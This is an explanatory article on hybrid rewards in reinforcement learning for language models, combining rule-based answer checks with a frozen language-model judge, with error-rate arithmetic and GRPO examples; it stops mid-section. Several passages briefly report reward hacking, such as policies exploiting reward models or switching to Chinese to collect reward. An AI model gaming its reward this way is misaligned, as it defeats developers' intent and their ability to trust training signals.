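# Hybrid Rewards in Reinforcement Learning: Rule-Based Checks with a Frozen Language Model as Judge

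## What is a hybrid reward, and what does the frozen judge do in it?

A hybrid reward scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning using both a rule-based check and a judge. In this stage of training, the model, called the policy, writes answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind that scored well. The rule-based check is a program that extracts the policy's final answer and compares it with a stored reference answer. The judge is a second language model prompted to decide whether the answer deserves reward. It is frozen, meaning that developers use a general-purpose model without fine-tuning it for judging and do not update its weights while the policy trains.

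The two graders can disagree. In an example from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a trigonometry question asks for β, where α and β are acute angles, sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10. The reference answer is π/4. The policy answered 45°, the same angle in degrees, and the rule-based check rejected it. The researchers then gave both answers to a small model from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen family that had no special training in checking answers. It converted 45° to π/4 radians and accepted the policy's answer.

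A rule for degrees would handle only one kind of mismatch, and the list of others has no obvious end. For example, a check also rejected n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 when the reference was the same quantity written with the binomial coefficient symbol. Some equivalences also depend on context, since 45 and π/4 can be the same angle, in degrees and radians, but not the same length.

### The training loop

Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers repeats one cycle:

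1. The training program draws a question from a dataset.
2. The policy writes several answers to it, with some randomness in the sampling so that they differ.
3. The reward function grades each answer, typically 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights, so that answers like the better-scoring ones become more probable and answers like the others less so. The changed policy then goes on to new questions.

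*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run with 32 questions per step, 16 answers per question and 10,400 steps. That comes to about 5.3 million graded answers, far too many for people to mark, so the grading has to be automatic. A hybrid reward changes only step 3. The policy learns from the judge only through the reward, which is a single number.

Step 4 needs a formula for turning rewards into adjustments. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For a group of $G$ answers to the same question, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, GRPO gives answer $i$ the advantage

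$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage raises the answer's probability and a negative one lowers it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the effect as the model becoming "more like the answers marked as correct and less like the others". The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the policy and, in DeepSeek's version, penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

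The trigonometry question shows the effect of a single wrong verdict. Suppose the policy writes eight answers: two give π/4, one gives 45°, and five are wrong. A rule-based check rewards only the two that give π/4. The group mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so those two get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six, including 45°, get −0.58. If a judge accepts 45°, the mean rises to 0.375 and the advantage of 45° becomes +1.29. Because GRPO scores each answer relative to its group, the π/4 answers also drop to +1.29 and the wrong ones to −0.77.

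When all eight answers earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question in that round. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic grading, notes that such groups are common even when the check makes no errors. A faulty check adds more. If all eight answers had been 45°, the check would have given them all zero, and a question the policy had mastered would have looked like one it could not do.

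### Two kinds of error

Refusing reward to a correct answer, as the rule-based check did with 45°, is a false negative. Giving reward to a wrong answer is a false positive. Gupta and Joshi define a rate for each:

$$\rho^- = P(\text{no reward} \mid \text{correct}), \qquad \rho^+ = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{wrong})$$

Most of the literature on hybrid rewards instead reports precision, the share of rewarded answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that are rewarded. In the group of eight, the rule-based check has a precision of 100%, since both answers it rewarded are right, and a recall of 67%, since it rewarded two of the three right answers. If the judge then accepts the third right answer, 45°, but also mistakenly accepts one of the five wrong answers, recall rises to 100% and precision falls to 75%.

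Recall is just $1 - \rho^-$. Precision is more slippery, because it depends on the policy as well as on the grader. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers are correct, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,(1 - \rho^-)}{p\,(1 - \rho^-) + (1 - p)\,\rho^+}$$

If a judge accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, its precision is 95% when the policy is right half the time. When the policy is right one time in ten, the same judge's precision is only 69%, because it sees many more wrong answers for each correct one. Precision measured on easy questions therefore overstates the judge's precision on hard ones.

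"Correct" here means that the final answer is right, because the rule-based checks and judges in a hybrid reward usually compare only final answers. Gupta and Joshi observe that the designer chooses this definition, and that someone who wants to reward sound reasoning should count a right answer from flawed steps as a false positive.

### Why rules came first

Before verifiable rewards caught on, the reward in this stage of training usually came from a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of answers to predict which one they would prefer. In *Tülu 3*, a fully documented training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) replaced the reward model with a program on tasks that a program could grade, and called the method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The policy, which they trained with PPO rather than GRPO, earned a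 fixed reward (10 in their runs) if the program confirmed the answer, and nothing otherwise. About half of their roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems, which the program graded by extracting the answer and checking for an exact match. The rest were instructions with constraints that code could test.

The gains were modest and mostly in the areas Lambert and colleagues had targeted. Their 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, while its average over all benchmarks rose by less than half a point. They also tried adding a reward model's scores to the reward from the program's check, found that this made results noisier, and advised against it. This is only weak evidence against hybrid rewards, because their reward model had learned general preferences between answers, whereas the judge in a hybrid reward usually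 has a reference answer to compare against.

*DeepSeek-R1* took rule-based rewards to a much larger scale two months later. The model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone received two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting its reasoning inside designated tags. It had to write final answers to mathematics problems in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find them. For programming problems, the correctness reward came from running the code against test cases. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

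DeepSeek said it kept neural reward models away from reasoning tasks because it had observed that they were open to reward hacking during large-scale training, meaning that the policy raises its reward by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task better. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the pipeline. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had already described rule-based validation as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". Gupta and Joshi list similar advantages for the field at large: a rule-based reward takes little computation, needs no human annotation, and was widely assumed to be hard to game.

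For mathematics, that assumption holds up fairly well, since an answer that passes the rules is nearly always right. The problem is that some correct answers fail them. Even DeepSeek did not use rules for every question. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a specially trained model that decided whether a response matched the reference answer when that answer was free-form text.

### What "frozen" means

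Several kinds of language model can supply a reward, and papers do not always keep their names apart.

The frozen judge is the simplest kind of judge. In *QWENLONG-L1*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to answer questions about long documents and used the term "hybrid reward" for an exact string match combined with a judge. Their judge was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small public model with 1.5 billion parameters. The prompt contained the question, the policy's answer and the reference answer. It instructed the judge to decide whether the two answers were equivalent without trying to solve the problem, then explain its decision and finish with a yes or a no. Wan and colleagues considered such a small model sufficient because comparing two answers is a fairly simple task. Other systems use much larger judges. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using the 72-billion-parameter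 Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to score responses against a reference answer, which avoids the false negatives that rules alone produce. *SearchArt* (2026), which trains an agent to search the web, applies rules first and uses a judge when they are inconclusive, for instance when an entity has several valid names or the answer is in another language.

The judge is "frozen" because its weights stay fixed while the policy's weights change. Its makers had already trained it at length, including to follow instructions, but nobody trained it further for this job.

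A trained verifier, by contrast, is a language model fine-tuned to check answers. It too normally stays fixed during the policy's training, but it needs extra training beforehand, which takes data. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) includes for comparison a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained to recognise equivalent answers using data generated by Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) compares rewards from an off-the-shelf Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with those from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 160,000 examples distilled from another model. Huang and colleagues built their own small verifier from only 1,000 questions. They sampled eight answers to each, had GPT-4o label them, and kept about 20,000 of the small model's judgments that agreed with those labels.

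A preference reward model, by contrast, scores a response on how much people, or a model standing in for them, would like it, generally without seeing a reference answer. For the general-purpose part of its training, DeepSeek built one from 66,000 pairs of responses. It had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair four times, shuffled the order to cancel any bias towards the response shown first, and kept only pairs with a clear gap. Such a model can reward helpfulness in an essay, where no reference exists, but it has no direct way to tell that 45° equals π/4. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

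Instead of freezing the grader, one can update it as the policy learns. *Cooper* (2025) does this by optimizing the policy and the reward model together. Its reward model sees the reference answer, as a frozen judge usually does, but differs in being updated. Updating also requires training examples. For negative examples, *Cooper* includes a prompt that has a language model write plausible but wrong solutions, similar in length to a correct one.

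Freezing the judge avoids that work. A developer needs only a prompt to start, although checking the judge's accuracy still requires some labelled judgments. When a better general-purpose model comes out, the developer can quickly swap it in without building a new training set. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) illustrates how easy it is to change judges. Its main judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the researchers had two judges from other model families regrade some of the same outputs to look for errors specific to that model.

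A frozen judge also gives the policy a fixed target. If the judge's standards drifted during training, a rising reward could mean either a better policy or a more lenient judge, and the reward curve alone would not show which. Freezing the weights does not quite guarantee identical verdicts, because language models normally choose their words with some randomness. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* set the sampling temperature to zero to remove this randomness and ran the judge on fixed hardware and software, which made its output almost deterministic. Huang and colleagues kept a temperature of 0.6 for judges that reason at length, because it reduces repetitive output, but such a judge can return different verdicts on the same answer. The drawback of a fixed target is that if the policy finds an answer that the judge wrongly rewards, the judge will keep rewarding it until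 someone intervenes.

A frozen judge accepts more forms of a correct answer than a rule-based check does, but it also brings a second fallible model into the training environment. When a rule-based check wrongly rejects 45°, a programmer can find the reason in the code and fix it. A judge's mistakes are harder to trace, and the text it grades comes from a policy that is constantly being trained to produce whatever earns reward. Huang and colleagues found benefits from adding a frozen judge, but still concluded that such graders, though more flexible, can make the environment "more complex and less robust". *SearchArt*, whose reward depends on a frozen judge, also acknowledges that a judge's rewards are less stable than those from rules.

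## How often do rule-based checks reject correct answers, and what does that cost training?

Common rule-based checks reject between 5% and 22% of correct answers on four datasets for training mathematical reasoning, and about half on general science questions. These figures come from Huang and colleagues, who drew 1,000 questions from each mathematics dataset and collected two answers to each from language models of different strengths, for a total of 8,000 answers. GPT-4o labelled every answer by comparing it with the reference, and two people who regraded a sample agreed with nearly all of its labels.

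The researchers tested three checks. The check in verl, a reinforcement learning framework, mostly compares character strings. Qwen-Math and Hugging Face's Math-Verify also parse LaTeX, the markup language in which models write formulas, so they can match some equal expressions that are written differently. The table gives each check's recall on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model.

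| Check | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 98% in every case, but the share of correct answers rejected depends heavily on the check. The main figure for mathematics, an average recall of 86%, matches the average for the verl check alone. The two checks that parse LaTeX average 92% and 93%.

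The rate of false rejections depends even more on the questions. Math-Verify accepts 95% of correct answers on MATH but 47% on WebInstruct-Verified, the general science set, which covers subjects such as physics and finance where answers are more varied and less structured.

Rule-based checks also reject a larger share of correct answers as the answering model gets stronger. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify's recall averaged only 92% for the DeepSeek models that reason at length, well below its recall for weaker models. They explain that strong models solve complex questions that weak ones cannot, and that the rules misjudge the answers to those questions more often. Suppose a check accepts 98% of correct answers to easy questions and 80% of correct answers to hard ones. If a weak model gets 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones right, the check's recall is 96%. If a stronger model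 gets the same 90 easy questions and 60 hard ones right, the same check's recall falls to 91%. This can also happen as a policy improves during training, and the extra rejections then fall on the hard questions it has just learned to solve.

### Which correct answers fail

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for correct answers among those rejected by a rule-based check called Prime Verifier. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write four responses to each problem in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a collection of more than 250,000 mathematics problems. They kept the 226,000 responses that put a final answer in the required box but failed the check. Two language models regraded these, and the researchers counted a response as a false negative only if both models accepted it. That left 87,000 false negatives, or 38.5% of the rejections. In a manual review of 200 of them, all but one were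 correct.

Of the answers the check rejected, 38.5% were correct. The share of all correct answers that it rejected was about one in ten, if nearly all of the roughly one million responses (four per problem) contained a boxed answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar figure, 10.4%, for a rule-based check on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

The share of rejected answers that are correct can change as the policy changes, even if the check rejects the same share of correct answers. If a check rejects every wrong answer and 10% of correct ones, about 2% of the rejected answers are correct when the policy is right 20% of the time, and about 36% are when it is right 85% of the time. A much larger share of a strong policy's rejected answers is therefore worth recovering.

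Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the false negatives into seven classes. Natural language in either answer was the most common cause, followed by formatting, then notation. The table gives one of their examples for each class.

| Cause | Reference answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
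| Equivalent expression | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Form of a number | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Order of a set | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
| Choice of symbol | α, β | a, b |

Some of these are debatable. A teacher who asked for an exact value might well reject 85.71 for 600/7, and another of the listed pairs accepts 1.3% for 1.27%. A developer who wants to recover false negatives has to decide how much rounding to allow, whether a program or a judge applies that decision.

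### What a rejected answer costs

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a hard question. Only one is correct, and the rule rejects it because of its form. All eight rewards are zero, so GRPO learns nothing from them. If the check had accepted the answer, the mean reward would have been 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.331. The correct answer's advantage would then have been

$$\frac{1 - 0.125}{0.331} \approx +2.65$$

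and the other seven would each have received about −0.38. No answer in a group of eight can have a higher advantage than +2.65 when rewards are 0 or 1. The false negative has removed the strongest push towards a correct answer that the algorithm could have given.

On an easy question, a false negative instead teaches the policy to avoid a correct way of writing the answer. If all eight answers are correct but the rule rejects one because it is written as 45° instead of π/4, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38.

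Xu and colleagues measured how often the first situation arises. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with GRPO on 5,000 hard questions, sampling eight answers per question, and had language models regrade the answers afterwards. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct answer for 50% of questions, compared with 35% by the language models' labels. So for about 15% of questions, the policy had produced at least one answer that the language models labeled correct, but Prime Verifier had rejected all eight. The gap narrowed later in training.

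These figures are probably at the high end, because the researchers chose questions that other models seldom passed. A question can have a low pass rate because it is hard or because the check cannot parse its answer, so selecting for hard questions can also select for questions whose answers the check cannot parse. False negatives made up about 20% of all answers in these runs, a much larger share than the one in ten correct answers estimated above for the whole collection.

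A check can also reject several correct answers in a group at once, because answers to the same question tend to take the same form, so an error on one makes an error on another more likely. If errors were independent, a check that missed 10% of correct answers would reject all four correct answers in a group only once in 10,000 times. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined almost 25,000 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group, where 0 means no clustering and 1 means that the check misgrades all of a group's answers or none of them. Clustering was strong for square roots and intervals and close to zero for units. Some of the clustering may come from question difficulty instead of answer form, since hard and easy questions have different error rates, and Xin did not separate the two.

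How long the damage lasts depends on whether the policy can avoid the forms that the check rejects. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested a case where it can. They trained policies on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a grader that was exact except that it gave no reward for correct answers containing the LaTeX code that opens a displayed formula. The policies first stopped using the code, then learned the arithmetic, and ended with a reward similar to that of policies trained on the exact grader, so the false negatives only delayed learning. Gupta and Joshi note that when the grader instead rejected correct answers in English, the policy switched to answering in Chinese, which earned the reward but which a developer would be unlikely to want.

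Real false negatives are harder for the policy to avoid. It isn't given the reference answer, so it can't predict that one reference will be "any odd number of participants" and another will be an interval instead of an inequality. When a dataset draws on many sources with different conventions, no single answer format will match them all. In Xu and colleagues' runs, the share of false negatives stayed high at every step, which suggests that those policies did not learn to avoid them by changing how they wrote their answers.

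### Better rules

One response is to improve the rules, which would keep the reward quick to compute and predictable. There is good evidence that this is worth doing first. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) used a program to rewrite 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or replacing a fraction with an equal one. Any rejected rewrite is therefore a false negative, and no person or model has to label it. Four configurations of common checks accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Math-Verify had the lowest rate, 53.8%, when set to read plain expressions, and accepted 79.9% when set to read LaTeX.

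Many of these false rejections are easy to fix. In its default LaTeX configuration, Math-Verify accepts ½ written as a LaTeX fraction but rejects the same fraction followed by a full stop. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of that configuration's failures. By Xin's counts, fixing those failures alone would raise its acceptance rate from 79.9% to about 98.6%.

Errors in extracting an answer from a response can matter as much as errors in comparing it with the reference answer. The grader released with *DAPO* (2025), a paper describing an open training system, looks for the answer after the last "Answer:" in a response. Qwen3 models often put the answer there inside a displayed formula, sometimes starting on the next line, and the grader misread it. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) added a second parser for these layouts and left the comparison unchanged. The measured score of a 4-billion-parameter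 Qwen3 model rose from 6.28% to 24.34%, so the original grader had missed about three quarters of the answers accepted with the second parser.

Even so, Xin's test cannot show whether better rules would be enough. It contains only rewrites that a program can produce and certify, so it has no cases like "odd" for "any odd number of participants". This also explains why Xin found mostly whitespace errors, while Xu and colleagues, who studied answers written by a model, found mostly errors involving natural language. Real models also do not produce Xin's rewrites in equal proportions, and Xin did not train a policy on the results.

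In Xin's study of GRPO groups, looser rules raised rewards only slightly on real answers. Replacing exact string matching with the most permissive of four rule sets, which allowed for small numerical differences, equivalent fractions and reordered sets, raised the average reward from 0.247 to 0.263. The share of groups in which all eight rewards were equal fell from 67.0% to 64.8%. There may have been few wrongly rejected answers to recover, since Qwen2.5-1.5B is a small model and many of its answers were plain numbers. But the rule sets could also all miss the same correct answers, and Xin notes that the disagreements that matter are between rules and human or model judgment, not among the rules.

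Loosening a rule can also let wrong answers through. One check in Xin's audit accepts a number if it differs from the reference by no more than one part in 10,000. This sensibly allows for rounding, but it also accepts wrong answers to counting problems, such as 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. The check rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more.

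The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared five existing checks and dropped two early. The Qwen2.5 check could lose the exponent when it read $a^2$, and Prime Verifier, the check in Xu and colleagues' audit, sometimes stalled. Of the remaining three, Math-Verify had lower rates of both false positives and false negatives than the original MATH check and DeepScaleR's. The report builds on Math-Verify but warns that it can still fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

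### Easier questions

The other response is to change the questions so that simple rules can check the answers. *DAPO* did this for its training set of 17,000 problems, keeping or creating questions with whole-number answers. If the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, a language model rewrote the question to ask for $a+b+c$. A program can compare whole numbers almost without error, once it has found them in the model's output.

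The conversion loses some information. The correct answer $(3+\sqrt{5})/2$ and the wrong answer $(2+\sqrt{6})/2$ both become 10. The rewritten question must also specify the simplest form, because $(6+\sqrt{20})/4$ equals $(3+\sqrt{5})/2$ but its parts add up to 30.

Developers can also leave out questions that are hard to check, and Xu and colleagues say this happens often. To test the effect, they trained the same models on either 5,000 DeepScaleR questions with simple answers or 5,000 Big-Math questions known to cause false negatives. Prime Verifier supplied the reward in both cases. The researchers compared the results on standard benchmarks and on HardVerify-Math, their own set of 250 questions whose answers are hard to check.

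| Model and training questions | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, easy to check | 53.0% | 72.6% | 38.6% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard to check | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, easy to check | 55.8% | 78.0% | 56.6% | 36.1% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, hard to check | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |

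On HardVerify-Math, both models scored higher after training on the hard-to-check questions, by 5.6 and 6.8 points, even though the check was misgrading some of their answers. Results on the other benchmarks are mixed. On AMC, a set of American competition problems, training on the hard-to-check questions raised one model's score by 6 points and lowered the other's by 8.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the answer's form, because the two sets of training questions come from different collections and may also differ in topic and difficulty. Half of HardVerify-Math also comes from Big-Math, which favours the models trained on other Big-Math questions. Still, the result suggests that filtering can hurt training. A developer who drops these questions avoids the check's errors on them, but also loses whatever the policy would have learned from them. Xu and colleagues then kept the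 questions and added a trained verifier to the rule-based check.

Filtering would discard more questions outside mathematics. Math-Verify rejects more than half of the correct answers in Huang and colleagues' general science set, so keeping only questions whose answers it can parse would remove a large part of the subject. Questions that call for an explanation in words also can't be rewritten to ask for a number such as $a+b+c$.

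## How are the rule's verdict and the judge's verdict combined?

When the rule and the judge each give a yes or no instead of a graded score, the simplest hybrid design rewards any answer that either one accepts. Other designs reward an answer only when both accept it, or use the rules to check something other than correctness. In the table, $r_{\text{rule}}$ and $r_{\text{judge}}$ are the two verdicts, each 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.

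| Design | Reward | Errors, compared with the rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $\max(r_{\text{rule}}, r_{\text{judge}})$ | Fewer false negatives, more false positives |
| Fallback judge | 1 if $r_{\text{rule}} = 1$, otherwise $r_{\text{judge}}$ | Same as the maximum |
| Agreement | $\min(r_{\text{rule}}, r_{\text{judge}})$ | Fewer false positives, more false negatives |
| Division of labour | $r_{\text{judge}}$ for correctness, with a separate rule for format | The judge's errors replace the rule's |

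### Accepting an answer on either verdict

Wan and colleagues used the maximum of the two verdicts to train QWENLONG-L1 on questions about long documents. They prompt the policy to finish with "Therefore, the answer is" and then its answer. A program extracts the answer, and both the rule and the judge compare it with the reference. They argue that answers to questions about documents have too many valid phrasings for strict matching alone, and they describe the combination as balancing the rule's precision with the judge's recall.

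The exact-match rule rejects nearly every wrong answer, but the judge can overturn any rejection, so a wrong answer earns full reward whenever the judge accepts it. The rule therefore does not protect precision in this design, and only prevents the judge from taking reward away from an answer that matches the reference.

Huang and colleagues run the rule-based check first and use the judge only on answers the check rejects. This gives the same reward as taking the maximum of the two verdicts, because when the rule accepts an answer, the maximum is 1 regardless of the judge's verdict. The two designs can differ only if the judge's verdicts vary from one run to the next. Xu and colleagues do the same with a trained verifier in place of the frozen judge.

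### The fallback's error rates

How often the fallback design makes mistakes depends on four numbers. Let $s$ be the rule's recall and $f$ its false positive rate. Among the answers the rule rejects, let $a$ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The rule has already accepted the easy matches, so the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor estimate of $a$ and $b$.

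A correct answer can earn reward in two ways. The rule accepts it, with probability $s$, or the rule rejects it and the judge accepts it, with probability $(1-s)a$. The same reasoning applies to a wrong answer, which gives

$$\text{recall} = s + (1-s)\,a, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = f + (1-f)\,b$$

Adding a fallback judge can recover the rule's false negatives, but it can also add false positives. The judge cannot reverse the rule's acceptances, so all of the rule's own false positives remain.

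In this worked example, 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the rule has a recall of 0.88 and no false positives. On the answers the rule rejects, the judge has a recall of 0.50 and a precision of 0.70. Huang and colleagues measured the judge's two figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on DeepScaleR answers that Math-Verify had rejected.

The rule accepts 528 of the 600 correct answers. It passes the other 72 correct answers and all 400 wrong ones to the judge, 472 in total. The judge accepts half of the 72, which is 36. Since 70% of the answers it accepts are correct, it must also accept about 15 wrong ones, or 3.9% of the 400. With the rule and judge combined, 564 correct answers and about 15 wrong ones earn reward. Compared with the rule alone, recall rises from 0.88 to 0.94 and precision falls from 1 to about 0.97.

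Whether that is a good trade depends on how many of the answers are correct. Suppose the questions are harder and only 100 of the 1,000 answers are correct, while the rule and the judge keep the same error rates.

| | 600 of 1,000 correct | 100 of 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers the rule accepts | 528 | 88 |
| Answers the judge has to grade | 472 | 912 |
| Correct answers the judge recovers | 36 | 6 |
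| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 15 | 35 |
| Recall | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Precision | 0.97 | 0.73 |

On the hard questions, the judge recovers 6 correct answers but accepts about 35 wrong ones, so more than a quarter of all rewarded answers are now wrong. The fallback design also skips only 9% of the judge calls that the maximum would make, down from 53% in the first case.

### Why hard questions make the same judge riskier

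The judge itself is no worse in the second column. Its precision falls because it sees far more wrong answers for each correct one.

*Odds Law* (2026) puts this in a form that is easy to apply. Express the chance that an answer is correct as odds, meaning correct answers divided by wrong ones. When a grader accepts an answer, the odds that it is correct go up by a fixed factor, the grader's recall divided by its false positive rate:

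$$\text{odds after acceptance} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

This assumes that the grader's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. For the judge in the example, $a/b$ is about 13. In the first case, the odds that a rejected answer was correct were 72 to 400, or 0.18. The judge's acceptance raises them to 2.3, a precision of 70%. In the second case, the odds were 12 to 900, or about 0.013, and the same factor raises them only to 0.17, a precision of 15%.

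By the same formula, most of the answers that the judge adds are right only if the odds that a rejected answer is right exceed $b/a$, here about 0.077. With this rule and this judge, the policy has to be right more than about 39% of the time for that to hold.

Xu and colleagues found that 38.5% of the answers Prime Verifier rejected were correct, compared with 15% in the first column of the table. If the judge had the same two error rates on those answers, about 89% of its acceptances would be right, more than in the example.

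False positives on hard questions also have a large effect in GRPO. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, the rule gives them all zero, which is harmless. A fallback judge that accepts 3.9% of wrong answers would accept at least one of the eight about 27% of the time, if its errors were independent. In most of those cases it would accept only one, and that answer would receive an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

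The example probably overstates how well the judge performs, because it keeps $a$ and $b$ constant while the questions get harder. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that general-purpose models lose about 20 points of accuracy on hard items when they act as verifiers. They also cite a language model that was much more lenient than the example's judge, accepting 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500. If $b$ were 33.6% and everything else stayed the same, precision would be 81% in the first case and 24% in the second.

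### Rule alone, judge alone, and both

Huang and colleagues measured all three arrangements on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, treating GPT-4o's labels as correct. The table shows recall and precision for Math-Verify and three frozen judges on two of the four datasets. "R1-Distill" refers to the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, which reason at length before answering, while the Qwen2.5 judge gives shorter explanations.

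| Grader | DeepScaleR recall | DeepScaleR precision | Skywork-OR1 recall | Skywork-OR1 precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 0.935 | 0.995 | 0.877 | 0.988 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B alone | 0.774 | 0.979 | 0.721 | 0.948 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B as fallback | 0.968 | 0.986 | 0.903 | 0.954 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B alone | 0.951 | 0.980 | 0.880 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B as fallback | 0.968 | 0.976 | 0.920 | 0.950 |
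| R1-Distill 7B alone | 0.927 | 0.985 | 0.882 | 0.967 |
| R1-Distill 7B as fallback | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.919 | 0.976 |

In every case, the combination has higher recall than either grader alone, typically about three points above the rule, but it loses some precision. Huang and colleagues describe the hybrid as keeping precision above 98%, which is true with the small R1-Distill judge on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, Skywork-OR1, precision is 95.4%, so 4.6% of rewarded answers are wrong, up from 1.2% with the rule alone.

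On DeepScaleR, the small R1-Distill judge accepted 50% of the correct answers that the rule had rejected, so the formula predicts a recall of 0.935 + 0.065 × 0.50, or 0.968, which is the measured value. On Skywork-OR1, the formula predicts a recall 1.2 to 1.5 points higher than the measured one for all six general-purpose judges. The formula is simple arithmetic, so the predicted and measured recall must come from measurements that differ in some way, perhaps in which answers they included. The judge's figures on rejected answers are also rough. A baseline that guessed at random should have accepted about half of the correct answers that the rule had rejected, but on DeepScaleR it accepted 30%, which suggests that there were few such answers.

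The small R1-Distill judge does surprisingly badly on its own, rejecting 23% of correct DeepScaleR answers. Huang and colleagues explain that small models can "overthink" simple cases, reasoning at length about two answers that plainly match and then rejecting the match. To reduce this, the researchers gave these judges only the two answers, without the question. When the judge is used as a fallback, it never receives most of the easy cases, because the rule has already accepted them.

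In the published figures, the rule accepts 93.5% of correct answers, the judge accepts 77.4%, and at least one of them accepts 96.8%. Both therefore accept about 74% (93.5 + 77.4 − 96.8), which means the judge accepts only roughly four in five of the correct answers that the rule accepts.

Size is only part of the explanation. The Qwen2.5 judge also has 1.5 billion parameters, but on its own it has 95% recall on DeepScaleR, higher than the rule's. As fallbacks on the same dataset, it and the small R1-Distill judge both accept about half of the correct answers that the rule rejected, but only 58% of the Qwen2.5 judge's acceptances are right, compared with 70% of the R1-Distill judge's. Huang and colleagues chose the R1-Distill judge for their training runs because of its results on these rejected answers, even though the Qwen2.5 judge was more accurate overall.

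Adding a rule to the judge helps mainly by accepting correct answers that the judge alone would reject. It does little to reduce the judge's false positives. A rule with almost no false positives rejects nearly every wrong answer, and these answers all go to the judge, as they would without the rule.

### Requiring both graders to agree

A developer who worries more about rewarding wrong answers than about rejecting correct ones can reward only answers that both the rule and the judge accept. If the rule accepts a share $p$ of wrong answers, and the judge accepts a share $q$ of those, the false positive rate falls from $p$ to $pq$. Recall also falls, because a correct answer now has to pass both graders.

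*MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a Stanford student project by Budianu and Bejar, studies this design for an arithmetic puzzle. The project uses MaxRL, an algorithm that gives extra weight to rare successes. If $K$ of $N$ answers earn reward, each success gets a weight of $(N-K)/K$, so with eight answers a lone success gets a weight of 7, while four successes get a weight of 1 each. If a wrong answer to a hard question passes the check and is the only one rewarded, it therefore gets the largest possible weight in the policy update. GRPO has a milder version of the same problem, since it gives a lone success among eight answers an advantage of +2.65.

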